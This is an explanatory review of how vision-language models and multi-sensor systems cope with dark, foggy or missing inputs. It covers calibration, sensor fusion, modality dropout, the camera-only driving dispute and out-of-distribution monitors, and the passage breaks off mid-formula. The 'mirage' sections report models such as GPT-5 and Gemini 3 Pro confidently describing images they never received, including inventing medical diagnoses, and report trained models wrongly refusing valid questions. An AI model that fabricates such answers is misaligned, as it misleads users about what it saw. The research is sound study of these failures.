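*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) compared stated and internal confidence on 100 food photographs with six types of damage, including blur, glare and low light. Qwen2-VL-2B's stated confidence averaged 87 to 90 percent in every condition, and in most conditions it separated right from wrong answers about as well as a coin toss. Its internal confidence separated them much better, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.99 except in severe darkness. SmolVLM, the other model, usually gave no number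 when asked for one.

Some of these figures rest on very few mistakes. The model was right on 99 percent of the undamaged photographs, so the AUROC there depends on a single error. The comparison under strong glare is more reliable because it includes 13 errors. In that comparison, internal confidence had an AUROC of 0.91 and stated confidence had 0.69.

In severe darkness, neither stated nor internal confidence reliably signalled errors. When Ferdous cut brightness to 15 percent and added noise, Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy fell from 99 to 22 percent, but its stated confidence fell by only 3 percentage points and its internal confidence by 6. The AUROC of internal confidence dropped to 0.62, which is indistinguishable from chance with so few photographs. In the fog study, the AUROC for Qwen3-VL-2B also fell, from 0.98 at 62.5 metres to 0.89 at 15.6 metres and 0.53 at 1.95 metres. Internal confidence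 can therefore help identify errors in mild conditions, but not in the severe conditions where most errors occur.

Confidence corrections learned in good light can also fail in severe darkness. Temperature scaling adjusts all of a model's confidence values with one number, chosen to make confidence match accuracy on a sample. Ferdous chose that number using undamaged photographs. The adjustment improved the match in most conditions, but in severe darkness it increased the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 65 to 76 percentage points.

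Stated confidence is sometimes a better signal than internal confidence. In Qwen3-VL-4B, the largest Qwen model in the fog study, stated confidence fell from 95 to 61 percent in the thickest fog, while internal confidence fell only from 100 to 84 percent. Many commercial models do not expose internal probabilities, so their users have only stated confidence and the abstain option.

### Images that never arrive

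Models often answer questions about an image confidently even when the image is missing. For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about pictures, such as "What is the license plate number shown?", and sent them to models without any picture. They called a reply a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any uncertainty. The leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages in more than 60 percent of cases on average. Gemini 3 Pro answered one question with a Texas number plate and another by saying that a crowd contained exactly 98 people.

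Models produced more mirages when instructions presupposed an image. When Asadi and colleagues added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90 to 100 percent of the time. The models' consumer apps detected missing images more often than their APIs did, but a line stating that there was one attachment removed this advantage. Software often adds such a line automatically, so if the upload then fails, the model receives false information about its inputs. Asking for a short answer has a similar effect. When Ahmed and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer directly, its mirage rate on black and unrelated images doubled from 45 to 90 percent.

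When asked to diagnose missing medical images, Gemini 3 Pro gave diagnoses of disease more often than it answered "normal". Asadi and colleagues requested a diagnosis 200 times for each of five image types, using a prompt that falsely said an image was attached. "Normal" was among the most common single replies, and the diseases named frequently included heart attack and melanoma.

Mirages can also earn good marks. The mirage score is the share of its accuracy that a model keeps without images:

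Mirage score = (accuracy without images / accuracy with images) × 100%

On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 answered 47.9 percent of questions correctly without the images and 76.0 percent with them. The ratio of the two, called the mirage score, was 63 percent. Averaged over six benchmarks, four leading models kept 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy when the images were removed. Some of this is luck, since random guessing among four options gets 25 percent right. A high mirage score therefore shows that a benchmark is a poor test of vision, but not that the model invents images, because a model that admitted it was guessing could score just as well.

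When the prompt told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for a best guess, the model's accuracy fell on all three benchmarks Asadi and colleagues tried. They interpret this as a switch to answering more conservatively. Without the notice, the model seems to use subtle patterns in the questions to answer as if it had the picture. Because the prompt asked for a guess, the experiment does not show how often the model would have declined to answer if allowed to.

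Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested later models in *Detect Before You Leap*, but gave them black or unrelated images rather than no image. Claude Opus 4.8 answered without expressing doubt in about 76 percent of those cases, Kimi-K3 in 92 percent and GPT-5.4 in 97 percent. These rates are probably too high, because they include replies that correctly described the unrelated image. When prompted to classify the image as related, unrelated or blank before answering, the models wrongly accepted only 15, 16 and 24 percent of these images. One table in the paper lists Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 instead, so the model versions are somewhat uncertain. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026.

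Models use images when they have them. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) removed the pictures from three benchmarks of everyday scenes, and the accuracy of seven open models fell to near chance. Yet when the models were offered an "unknown" option without a picture, six of the seven never chose it, and the seventh chose it 11 percent of the time. Two of those six, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-VL-32B, chose it about 80 percent of the time when the picture was three-quarters random noise. These two models therefore detected a bad image more easily than a missing one, unlike ordinary software.

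### Hidden objects and driving

A smear on the lens may hide one object and leave the rest of the scene clear. Lan and colleagues reproduced this by blacking out exactly the object that a question asked about, such as a baseball glove. On one benchmark, the models still reported the object as present in 67 to 94 percent of cases. The black outline may have helped them identify it, but they still reported it in 44 to 84 percent of cases when a full rectangle covered it. Inferring a glove from a baseball field is reasonable, but the reply does not show whether the model saw the glove or inferred it.

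Lan and colleagues compared the probabilities that the models assigned to "yes" and "no" and found that the models favored "yes" less strongly when the object disappeared, even where the answer stayed the same. A program with access to those probabilities could use the change as a warning.

DriveBench, a 2025 benchmark, tested 12 vision-language models on driving questions with clean images, corrupted images and no images. According to Fauzan and Surya's summary, the models often answered from general knowledge or clues in the text, especially when the image was degraded or missing. General knowledge fails in unusual cases, such as when the car ahead has stopped in fog.

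### Step-by-step reasoning

Asking a model to reason in writing before it answers is one possible remedy. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, 2026) tested it on ten models that take video, sound and text. In each example, all three inputs initially showed or described the same thing, such as a barking dog. The researchers then replaced one, two or all three inputs with unrelated material and gave the models the option to abstain.

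When all three inputs were replaced, human annotators judged abstaining to be right in about 98 percent of cases. When answering directly, the models abstained in 14 to 81 percent of cases. Their confidence stayed high, with Gemini 2.5's at 97 to 98 percent.

Written reasoning raised confidence further. In six of the eight models with available probabilities, confidence was at or near 100 percent no matter how many inputs conflicted. One likely reason is that researchers measure the probability of the final letter, which is almost certain to follow once the written reasoning reaches an answer. A developer who reads confidence from that last step is then measuring whether the letter matches the model's written reasoning.

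The effect on abstention was mixed. Averaged over all conditions, eight of the ten models came closer to the human judgments, partly because they abstained less when one good input remained and the question was still answerable. But some models did worse when abstaining was right. With all three inputs replaced, Gemini 2.0's abstention rate dropped from 81 to 51 percent in one version of the test. These are older models, and they were tested on conflicting inputs, which may affect models differently from dark or missing inputs.

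### What developers can change

The simplest remedy is to tell the model which inputs are present, with a notice such as "front camera: no frame for 3 seconds; wrist camera: working". The notice should come from a check of the data that arrived, not from a fixed template. The evidence for this remedy is indirect, since Asadi and colleagues measured accuracy rather than abstention, but the notice adds only a few words to the prompt. Prompts should also drop phrases such as "based on the image" when there may be no image.

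An abstain option should state the reason for abstaining, and the question should ask what an object is rather than whether it is there. A stronger prompt can make the model refuse too often. Ahmed and colleagues told Qwen2.5-VL-7B to abstain when the image did not support the question, which cut mirages to 7 percent but made the model decline 38 percent of valid questions. When they had it judge first whether the image was relevant, mirages fell below 1 percent, but wrongful refusals rose to 71 percent.

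Another method is to ask the question twice, with the image and without it, and compare the replies. If they match, the answer may not depend on the image. Matching words are weak evidence by themselves, because a banana is usually yellow in the picture as well. Where probabilities are available, Ahmed and colleagues define a finer measure:

Evidence advantage = log p(answer | question, image) − log p(answer | question, blank image)

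Suppose a model gives "yellow" a probability of 90 percent with the image and 85 percent with a blank one. Using natural logarithms, the advantage is 0.06, so the image contributed almost nothing. If the probability with the blank image were 5 percent, the advantage would be 2.9. In thick fog the advantage should be close to zero, since Qwen3-VL-2B's average internal confidence was 81 percent at 1.95 metres and 82 percent on a plain grey image. Asadi and colleagues report that a companion system for heart images that makes similar comparisons reduced mirages to zero. The second query roughly doubles the computation, so a developer might reserve it for answers that trigger an action.

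Comparison does not catch a frozen camera that keeps sending an old frame, because the model's answer still depends on the image. Only a check outside the model, such as one that compares successive frames, can detect this fault.

Developers who can retrain a model can teach it to refuse questions when the relevant image is missing. Ahmed and colleagues trained models on questions paired with the proper image, a black image and two kinds of unrelated image, with a refusal as the correct answer for the last three. Across ten models, some of which they trained more than once, mirage rates fell from 45–88 percent to 3–18 percent. Adding only black images did not work, because the model learned to refuse those but still answered 92 percent of questions paired with unrelated images.

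The trained models had most difficulty with unrelated images of the same type, such as another patient's X-ray. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, mirages fell only from 38 to 24 percent on such images, but from 74 to 0.4 percent on black images. Training also caused the models to wrongly refuse valid questions, at rates that varied from 3.5 to 25 percent between runs that differed only in their random starting point. One version declined more often as valid images became blurrier, from 22 percent of questions without blur to 75 percent at the strongest blur, although its training included no blurred images.

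Ferdous recommends checking image quality before the model receives the question, as do Fauzan and Surya, but neither study tested such a check. It would not rely on the model's own confidence, which hardly changed in severe darkness and thick fog.

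## Combining sensors so that one can fail

Software cannot recover what fog has hidden from a camera, but a radar or LiDAR pointing the same way may still measure it. Combining data from several sensors, called sensor fusion, makes a system more accurate in normal conditions and may keep it working when one sensor fails. It can also make results worse, because a faulty sensor can corrupt the data from a working one.

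### Weighting sensors by their errors

Suppose a camera and a radar both measure the distance to the car ahead. Each gives an estimate x and a standard deviation σ, which is the typical size of its error. Inverse-variance weighting, the textbook way to combine them, gives each estimate a weight of 1/σ²:

Fused estimate = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Fused σ = 1 / √(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

In clear air the camera estimates 20 metres with a σ of 2, and the radar 24 metres with a σ of 1. Their weights are 0.25 and 1, so the fused estimate is (0.25 × 20 + 1 × 24) / 1.25 = 23.2 metres. Its σ is 0.9, smaller than either sensor's. If the errors are independent and average out to zero, no other weighted average is more accurate.

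Then fog arrives, and the camera software estimates 40 metres. Like the vision-language models that stay confident in thick fog, it reports a small error, with a σ of 0.5:

| Situation | Camera (reported σ) | Radar (reported σ) | Fused (reported σ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 20 m (2 m) | 24 m (1 m) | 23.2 m (0.9 m) |
| Fog, camera error understated | 40 m (0.5 m) | 24 m (1 m) | 36.8 m (0.4 m) |
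| Fog, camera error correct | 40 m (10 m) | 24 m (1 m) | 24.2 m (1.0 m) |

In the middle row, the system would have done better with the radar alone, yet the error it reports is the smallest of the three. When the system uses the camera's true σ of 10, the same bad reading adds almost no error. A second sensor therefore helps only if the system has a roughly accurate estimate of how reliable each sensor is at that moment.

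Fixed weights cause a milder version of the same problem. With the clear-air weights, a fifth of the estimate comes from the camera. Once the camera's true σ exceeds 3 metres, the fused distance is less accurate than the radar's measurement alone.

Disagreement between the sensors can reveal that a reported error is wrong. In clear air the estimates differ by 4 metres, less than twice the 2.2 metres that the reported errors would typically produce. In the middle row they differ by 16 metres, about 14 times the expected 1.1 metres, so at least one of the reported errors must be wrong, although two sensors alone are not enough to tell which.

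### Early, late and gated fusion

Most current systems learn how to combine sensors instead of using a formula. Early fusion joins the raw data, or features computed from it, into one block and trains a single network on it. The network can learn fine correspondences, such as which pixels belong to which LiDAR point. When the LiDAR stops, the software usually fills its part of the block with zeros, a pattern that may never have appeared in the training data.

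Late fusion runs a separate detector on each sensor's data and merges the results. If one sensor stops, the system can carry on with the other detector's output. But neither detector uses the other sensor's data, so a pedestrian who is faint in both may go undetected.

Gated fusion processes each sensor separately, then uses a small network, the gate, to set the sensors' weights from the data. It works like inverse-variance weighting with learned weights. The gate should give an absent or poor input a low weight, but this depends on how it was trained.

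Alam (2026), in *Robust Cross-Modal Foundation Model Perception for Underwater Robots under Degraded Visual Conditions*, tested this with paired camera and sonar recordings from a test pool. The models had to recognise five kinds of underwater object. Alam made the camera images darker, murkier, bluer and more blurred in four steps and left the sonar unchanged. The scores are averages of the accuracy for each kind of object, so guessing would get 20 percent:

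| Method | Clear images | Worst images |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 62% | 46% |
| Sonar only | 36% | 36% |
| Joined features, no gate | 65% | 43% |
| Gate trained on clear images | 62% | 38% |
| Gate trained on clear and degraded images | 63% | 62% |

The gate trained only on clear images did worse than the camera alone on the most degraded ones. Its training had never rewarded giving the sonar more weight. The gate trained on degraded images raised the sonar's average weight from 14 to 41 percent. The sonar helped most against murk and blur, and made no difference when Alam removed only colour, at the strongest setting.

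These figures somewhat overstate the better gate's performance, because Alam tested it on the same kinds and strengths of degradation that it had trained on. The test set was also small, and the software gave the models each object's location in the picture.

Driving systems have a similar weakness. Mohan (2026), in *Perception Beyond the Visible*, reports that sensor failures and calibration drift can lower the scores of leading camera-LiDAR systems by 5 to 16 percentage points on a test of labeling every object and surface in a scene. Mohan's system estimates how unreliable the camera features are and gives them less weight when they are less reliable. Its score fell by 1.2 points under sensor failures, compared with about 5 for the comparison system.

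### Replacing what is missing

When an input is absent altogether, developers can replace it or design the system to do without it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Multimodal Learning with Missing Modality*, reviewed 354 papers and sorted the methods into four families:

| Family | What happens when an input is absent |
|---|---|
| Modality imputation | The software fills the gap with zeros, copied data or generated data |
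| Representation-focused models | The model estimates the missing features, or relies on training that made the features of different inputs agree |
| Architecture-focused models | One network accepts any number of inputs and processes those that arrived |
| Model combinations | The system chooses or combines models trained for different sets of inputs |

Filling in a missing input with zeros is simple, and researchers often use it as the baseline for other methods. Some methods copy the missing input from a training example with the same label, which cannot work after deployment because the system doesn't yet know the label. Searching for the most similar example avoids that problem but takes more computing time and memory. Wu and colleagues point out that copied data also suits only simple tasks such as classification, not tasks that need an answer for every pixel.

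Repeating the last video frame can bridge a short network interruption. If the camera has stopped for good, the same trick hides the fault.

Generative models can produce a more convincing substitute, such as a depth map made from a colour photograph. This may give the main model input in a form it can use, but like an enhanced image, it adds no new measurement, so a safety check should never count it as a second sensor.

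In *MuteBench*, Zheng, Kan and colleagues (2026) measured when such reconstruction helps. They removed parts of 12-lead heart recordings and trained a generative model to fill the gaps. They then compared the AUROC of three diagnostic models on the filled recordings with their AUROC on recordings that had zeros in the gaps.

Reconstruction raised the average AUROC by 0.001 to 0.038 when gaps covered half of each lead, but when whole leads were missing, it lowered the score in all six comparisons, by 0.006 to 0.028. The generative model worked on one lead at a time, so it had no data from the patient for reconstructing a missing lead. A model that used the remaining leads might do better.

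Engineers can sometimes change the software so that a system works without a failed sensor. Wu and colleagues note that temperature swings on Mars disabled the tilt sensor (inclinometer) on NASA's Ingenuity helicopter. NASA sent a software patch that changed how the navigation system initialised.

### Training with sensors removed

Modality dropout prepares a model for missing inputs by removing one at random during training, so the model cannot depend entirely on any single input. Developers can use it with almost any network, and it adds no computation once the model is deployed.

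Kurosawa (2026), in *Two kinds of robustness are not the same*, tested random channel removal during training on detectors for earthquakes, small tremors around a borehole and machine faults. Each detector received eight channels of data. In training, each channel had a 20 percent chance of removal, but at least one was always kept.

Kurosawa's main model has eight parallel branches and three output stages, so that some can fail. The comparison below includes a much simpler convolutional network. The AUROC here measures how well a detector separates events from stretches of data without any:

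| Condition | Redundant model, with dropout | Redundant model, no dropout | Simple network, with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| All channels, no added noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 of 8 channels lost | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| Noise about 3 times as strong as the signal | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

Dropout accounted for nearly all of the improvement in robustness to lost channels, and the simple network did as well as the elaborate one. The simple network did better when seven of the eight channels were missing, scoring 0.74 against 0.59.

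When the sensors were noisy instead, the simple network's performance fell to chance, even though it had the same training. A developer who tests a system by unplugging sensors therefore learns little about how it will handle noisy ones.

Kurosawa then tested why the redundant model withstood noise. Switching off all but one branch and one output stage lowered its AUROC in heavy noise only from 0.90 to 0.85, while training it without dropout lowered it to 0.60. Kurosawa concludes that the training matters more than the redundancy. But the training cannot be the whole explanation, because it did not protect the simple network from noise. Something else in the larger model, perhaps the shared layers before its branches, must contribute. The noise was artificial, and the task was easy enough that every detector was almost perfect without noise.

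### When the LiDAR fails

Kurosawa's eight channels carry similar data, so one can often replace another. A camera and a LiDAR measure different things, and plain modality dropout works much less well for them.

The evidence comes from detectors that find cars, pedestrians and other objects around a vehicle. Researchers score them by mean average precision (mAP). A detector assigns a confidence to each object it reports. With a lower confidence threshold, it finds more of the real objects but also reports more false ones. Average precision is the area under the curve that plots precision (the share of reported objects that are real) against recall (the share of real objects found). The mAP is the mean of average precision over all object classes, given here on a scale from 0 to 100.

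In *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) tested three detectors that combine camera and LiDAR features in a shared top-down map of the surroundings. The detectors scored 66.9 to 68.9 with all sensors working, but all three scored 0.0 without LiDAR, even though every camera still worked. A detector that used only cameras scored 32.6 on the same scenes, so the images contained plenty of usable information. The fused detectors had learned to depend on the LiDAR, and its empty features corrupted the shared map.

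Zhang and colleagues first tried plain modality dropout on one of the three, BEVFusion-MIT. Half the training examples had both sensors, a quarter had only cameras and a quarter had only LiDAR. The score without LiDAR rose to 12.1, but the score with all sensors fell from 66.9 to 56.1, and even the score without cameras fell.

Their own method, Grace-BEV, keeps a route through the network that never needs the LiDAR. Two "experts" turn the camera images into a map. Expert A uses LiDAR measurements to place what the cameras record, and Expert B estimates the distances from the images alone. A small network called the router examines the LiDAR features and outputs a number α between 0 and 1:

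Camera map = α × (map from Expert A) + (1 − α) × (map from Expert B)

A second gate then receives this camera map and the LiDAR features. It multiplies each element by a learned weight between 0 and 1, so it can suppress LiDAR features in one part of the map and keep them in another.

The training has three phases:

1. Expert B learns from cameras alone, starting from an existing camera-only detector.
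2. The router and the gate learn to combine the sensors, with modality dropout, while the rest of the network stays fixed.
3. The whole network trains together at a very low learning rate, still with modality dropout.

| Detector | All sensors | No LiDAR | No cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-MIT | 66.9 | 0.0 | 56.2 |
| BEVFusion-MIT with plain dropout | 56.1 | 12.1 | 44.1 |
| BEVFusion-MIT with Grace-BEV | 68.3 | 32.8 | 63.6 |
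| MEFormer, a transformer design | 70.5 | 41.0 | 62.1 |

Without LiDAR, Grace-BEV does about as well as the camera-only detector, as a fallback should. It adds 1.2 million parameters to the original 40.8 million and raises the processing time on a data-centre chip from 40.76 to 40.81 milliseconds. MEFormer and two other transformer designs scored higher without LiDAR, at 37.8 to 41.0, but they are about twice the size.

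The order of training was essential. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same network all at once, it scored 41.6 with all sensors and 4.8 without LiDAR. When they kept the three phases but never removed the LiDAR in training, the network scored 5.2 without it.

The router's contribution is less certain. Using only Expert B whenever the LiDAR failed scored 31.6, 1.2 points less than the router. The router's average α without LiDAR was about 0.49, yet fixing α at 0.5 scored only 24.1. An empty LiDAR scan should produce nearly the same α every time, so the fixed setting should have scored closer to the router.

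Bad weather is harder to handle than a dead sensor because it can degrade camera and LiDAR data at once. Zhang and colleagues simulated several weather conditions at five strengths each. Darkness degrades only the camera images, and BEVFusion-MIT still scored 62.1 at the darkest level, where a camera-only detector scored 2.0. Their simulated snow degrades the images and also adds false LiDAR points. In the second-heaviest snow, BEVFusion-MIT scored 7.0 and a LiDAR-only detector scored 11.9, so adding cameras lowered the score. Grace-BEV scored 12.1 in the same snow. In the heaviest snow, no detector exceeded 2.6.

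Separate experts and a router don't guarantee robustness in other systems. *MuteBench* compared six ways of combining medical sensors on nine datasets, with a fifth or half of the inputs removed. Designs that route data among many experts lost the most AUROC in 16 of the 18 comparisons. When half the inputs were removed from heart recordings, these designs lost an average of 0.058, while a design that separates information the inputs share from information specific to each input lost 0.019. None of the designs was built, as Grace-BEV was, around one expert trained to work without the main sensor.

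Zheng and colleagues also tested a model trained with up to 40 percent of its inputs removed. On data from wearable sensors, its AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.86 when half the inputs were missing. Developers should choose dropout rates that cover the largest loss of inputs they expect.

### How a second input can weaken the first

A model trained on two kinds of input can perform worse when one is missing than a model trained only on the other. In *Do More Modalities Always Help?*, Sui, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained some models on text and pictures and others on text alone, then tested both with text alone. The models trained only on text did better in 26 of 27 combinations of model and dataset.

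Removing the picture lowered the jointly trained models' F1 score by 4.7 points on average and 20.3 at most. The F1 score combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100. Part of that loss is unavoidable, since the picture held real information. Comparing these models with text-only models isolates the avoidable part, because both kinds of model had the same evidence during the test.

The losses tended to be larger in designs that mix the two inputs more closely. Sui and colleagues looked for the cause in the layers that combine text and pictures. Each layer responds most strongly to certain patterns in its input, represented as directions in a high-dimensional space. Joint training had rotated these directions away from those of the text-only model, and the further they rotated, the larger the loss without the picture (a correlation of 0.91). This correlation does not prove that the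 rotation causes the loss.

An experiment by Sui and colleagues gives the idea some support. They turned the main directions of one such layer partway back towards the text-only model. In a model that mixes text and pictures closely, this raised the F1 score without pictures by 8.1 points and lowered the score with pictures by only 0.1.

Retraining the model both with and without pictures worked better than the single-layer repair when the picture was missing. It raised the score without pictures by 13.6 points, lowered the score with pictures by 0.9 and took about a fifth more time. In BLIP-2, the only vision-language model in the comparison, retraining gained 4.4 points and the repair gained almost nothing. The repair therefore suits developers who cannot accept any loss of accuracy when both inputs are present, and retraining is probably better for others.

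### The dispute over camera-only driving

Carmakers disagree about whether extra sensors are worth these complications. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and dropped ultrasonic sensors in 2022, according to the Turkish news report *Elon Musk'tan robotaksi itirafı* (DonanımHaber). Tesla's production cars also have no LiDAR. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued in 2025 that LiDAR and radar can make a car less safe because their data may conflict with data from the cameras.

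Musk's argument has some support. Alam's gate, which had not been trained for murky conditions, and the detectors in simulated snow both did worse with two sensors than with one. Cameras alone also cost less, and a company that uses one type of sensor can put all its effort into making that sensor work.

However, removing the radar removes the evidence of a conflict and leaves the camera's error in place. In the fog example, a camera-only car would act on a distance of 40 metres, with no other measurement to contradict it. That distance is further from the radar's 24 metres than the badly fused estimate of 36.8 metres. Extra cameras help when dirt covers one lens, but darkness and fog affect them all.

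When its two sensors conflict, a car can also assume the shorter distance and slow down without knowing which sensor is wrong. However, a false radar echo would then make the car brake unnecessarily, which is dangerous on a motorway. How often each kind of error occurs matters more than whether the sensors ever disagree.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, equips its sixth-generation system with 13 cameras, 4 LiDARs and 6 radars. In TechRadar's *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can’t support fully autonomous driving systems*, co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov argues that a driverless service has to do better than roughly match a human driver, and that with weak sensors the gains in safety level off too early. He accepts that people drive with their eyes alone and that cameras are a reasonable choice for driver assistance or for roughly human-level driving. In one incident,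 a branch caught in a Waymo car's wipers blocked a camera, and the car drove itself back to its depot. This shows that the car could cope with a blocked camera, but not whether it needed LiDAR to do so.

According to DonanımHaber, Musk has acknowledged that detecting objects in low light is one of the main obstacles to longer night hours for Tesla's robotaxis. Earlier in 2026, he had shared an image reconstructed from the cameras' photon counts as evidence that the cameras work at night and in glare. Using photon counts can avoid losses in later image processing, but it cannot remove shot noise. LiDAR supplies its own light, so it depends far less on street lamps than cameras do.

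Crash statistics for Tesla's and Waymo's robotaxis cannot isolate the effect of the sensors, because the companies also differ in their software and operating areas. The same is true of the Tesla crashes that NHTSA is investigating. TechRadar, citing the news site Electrek, reports that Tesla's robotaxis crash at three times the human rate and that Waymo's cars are 17 times safer than human drivers. However, Tesla's robotaxis had driven only 380,000 miles without a human driver, against 220 million for Waymo's. A fairer test would run the same recorded drives, in darkness, glare and fog, through one system trained for cameras alone and another trained for all the sensors.

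## Detecting inputs the model cannot handle

A car with cameras and radar needs to detect which of them has become unreliable in fog, while a car with only cameras needs to detect when it can no longer rely on them at all. A runtime monitor is software that makes such checks while a system is working. Several things can be wrong, and a monitor that catches one may miss the others.

### Unusual inputs, impaired sensors and wrong answers

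An input can be unlike the training data, the sensor can be impaired, or the model's answer can be wrong. Any of these can happen without the others, as some invented cases from a kitchen robot show:

| Situation | Unusual input | Impaired sensor | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot correctly names a cup shaped like a frog | Yes | No | No |
| The robot calls an ordinary bowl a cup, in good light | No | No | Yes |
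| The lens is fogged, the training data had many fogged images, and the robot misses a cup | No | Yes | Yes |
| A new kind of smear covers one corner, and the robot correctly names a cup in the centre | Yes | Yes | No |

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection flags inputs so different from the training data that nobody should rely on the model's output. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier et al., 2026) distinguishes it from two other kinds of monitoring. One checks whether the system is within its operational design domain, the conditions its engineers designed it for, such as a minimum visibility. The other looks for inputs on which this particular model is likely to fail, whether or not they are unusual. The paper cites earlier work showing that OOD detection is at best a rough proxy for detecting the model's errors, because models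 handle some unfamiliar inputs well and get some familiar ones wrong.

Unusual inputs also come in two main types. In a covariate shift, the kinds of objects are the same but they look different, as they do after dark. If x is the image and y the correct label, this changes p(x), the distribution of images, but leaves p(y | x), the probability of each label given the image, unchanged. In a semantic shift, the input contains a kind of object the model was not trained to recognize, such as a dog shown to a model trained only on cars and trucks.

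Sensor faults and bad weather usually cause covariate shifts. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists blurred cameras, worn mountings that let a sensor vibrate, and more fog or rain than the designers expected. It also lists a software module that reports temperature in Celsius to a system that expects Fahrenheit.

The formal definition fits mild degradation best. A cup is still recognisable in a slightly dim picture. When the picture is too dark to show the cup, the same black frame could have come from any object in the kitchen, so p(y | x) has changed too. A developer therefore wants the model to work normally in light fog but raise an alarm in thick fog, although both are the same type of shift.

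### Scores computed from the model

Most OOD detectors compute a score from a model that developers have already trained for another task. A classifier gives each possible label k a raw number z_k, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Maximum softmax probability, the simplest detector, flags an input if the largest of these probabilities is below a threshold. That probability is the same internal confidence that stayed high in fog, so the detector can miss foggy inputs.

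The energy score uses the overall size of the logits as well:

E = −log Σ_k exp(z_k)

A higher energy, meaning a less negative one, indicates a less familiar input. In an invented example, a classifier knows only cups, plates and bowls:

| Image | Logits (cup, plate, bowl) | Maximum softmax probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cup | 8, 2, 1 | 99.7% | −8.0 |
| Cup in fog | 2, 1, 0 | 66.5% | −2.4 |
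| Cat | 3, −3, −4 | 99.7% | −3.0 |

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, which are the same for the clear cup and the cat. A softmax threshold of 80 percent would reject the fog but accept the cat as a cup, while an energy threshold of −5 would reject both. Real logits rarely separate inputs this cleanly, and Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) note in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that maximum softmax probability still matches or beats many newer methods on standard tests.

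Other detectors use features, the numbers that a network computes just before its final layer. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features f lie from the average features μ_c of each class c, and keeps the smallest result:

D² = min_c (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how widely each feature varies in the training data and how the features vary together. Suppose two independent features have standard deviations of 4 and 1. An input that differs from the average cup by 4 in the first feature is 4/4 = 1 unit away, while an input that differs by 4 in the second is 4/1 = 4 units away. The detector therefore tolerates large changes in features that varied a lot during training, which usually makes sense but can hide a fault.

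### Checking the sensor directly

A developer can also examine the raw frame before any model processes it. These checks are old and take little compute, and each typically misses a particular kind of problem.

An exposure check counts the pixels that are almost black or almost white. If 40 percent of the pixels in an 8-bit image have values of 250 or above, the sun or a lamp has probably washed it out. Pixel counts can miss a dark scene because the camera's automatic gain can amplify a dim frame, along with its noise, to normal brightness. The check should therefore also read the gain and exposure time, since a camera with both at maximum lacks enough light even if the image looks bright.

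Software can detect a blocked lens by comparing frames while the camera moves. As a robot drives forward, the scene shifts in the image, but mud on the lens stays in the same place. The same comparison detects a frozen camera, because every pixel repeats from frame to frame. This method cannot work while the robot stands still in an empty room.

Fog lowers contrast more than brightness, so a fog check might measure the spread of pixel values. However, a blank white wall also has low contrast, so the check could mistake it for fog. The developer could instead check something whose appearance is known, such as a marker on the robot's arm, but a marker half a metre away remains sharp in fog that hides a person at 20 metres.

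Comparing sensors covers some of these gaps. In the earlier example, a camera and a radar differed by 14 times the expected amount, so software could raise an alarm even if both frames looked normal. This method requires overlapping sensors, and it misses errors that both sensors share.

None of these checks would flag a cat among the crockery, because the camera that took the picture is working properly. Conversely, a detector built from a model's features may be poor at detecting problems with the camera. Developers train models on varied images so that blur and dim light change the features as little as possible, and Li and colleagues point out that this conflicts with using the same model's output to signal such changes. As a model gets better at coping with mild fog, its features may contain less information about the fog.

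### Setting the threshold

Every detector needs a threshold, and adjusting it to miss fewer problems tends to cause more false alarms. Here, the AUROC measures how well the scores separate unusual inputs from ordinary ones, without requiring a choice of threshold.

A detector with a good AUROC can still miss many unusual inputs when its false alarm rate is kept low. Suppose the scores of ordinary images follow a bell curve centred on 0 and those of unusual images follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The AUROC is 0.92. If the developer accepts false alarms on 5 percent of ordinary images, the threshold must be 1.64, and the detector misses 36 percent of unusual images. To catch 95 percent of them at the same false alarm rate, the centres of the curves would have to be 3.3 apart, giving an AUROC of 0.99.

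Researchers therefore also report the false-positive rate at 95 percent, or FPR@95, but they define it in two ways. Some use it for the share of ordinary inputs flagged when the detector catches 95 percent of unusual ones. Li and colleagues use it for the share of unusual inputs accepted when the detector accepts 95 percent of ordinary ones. Across 14 image models, they found that logit-based detectors missed an average of more than 60 percent of unusual images while wrongly flagging 5 percent of ordinary ones.

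Developers usually choose the threshold using a sample of ordinary data. If that sample comes only from sunny days, dusk images that the model can handle may constantly trigger the alarm.

### Rare faults and false alarms

Even a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 produces mostly false alarms when faults are rare. Suppose one frame in 1,000 is impaired, and a detector catches 95 percent of impaired frames and wrongly flags 5 percent of good ones. In 100,000 frames, it flags 95 of the 100 impaired frames and 4,995 of the 99,900 good ones. The chance that an alarm is right follows from Bayes' rule, where p is the share of impaired frames, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate:

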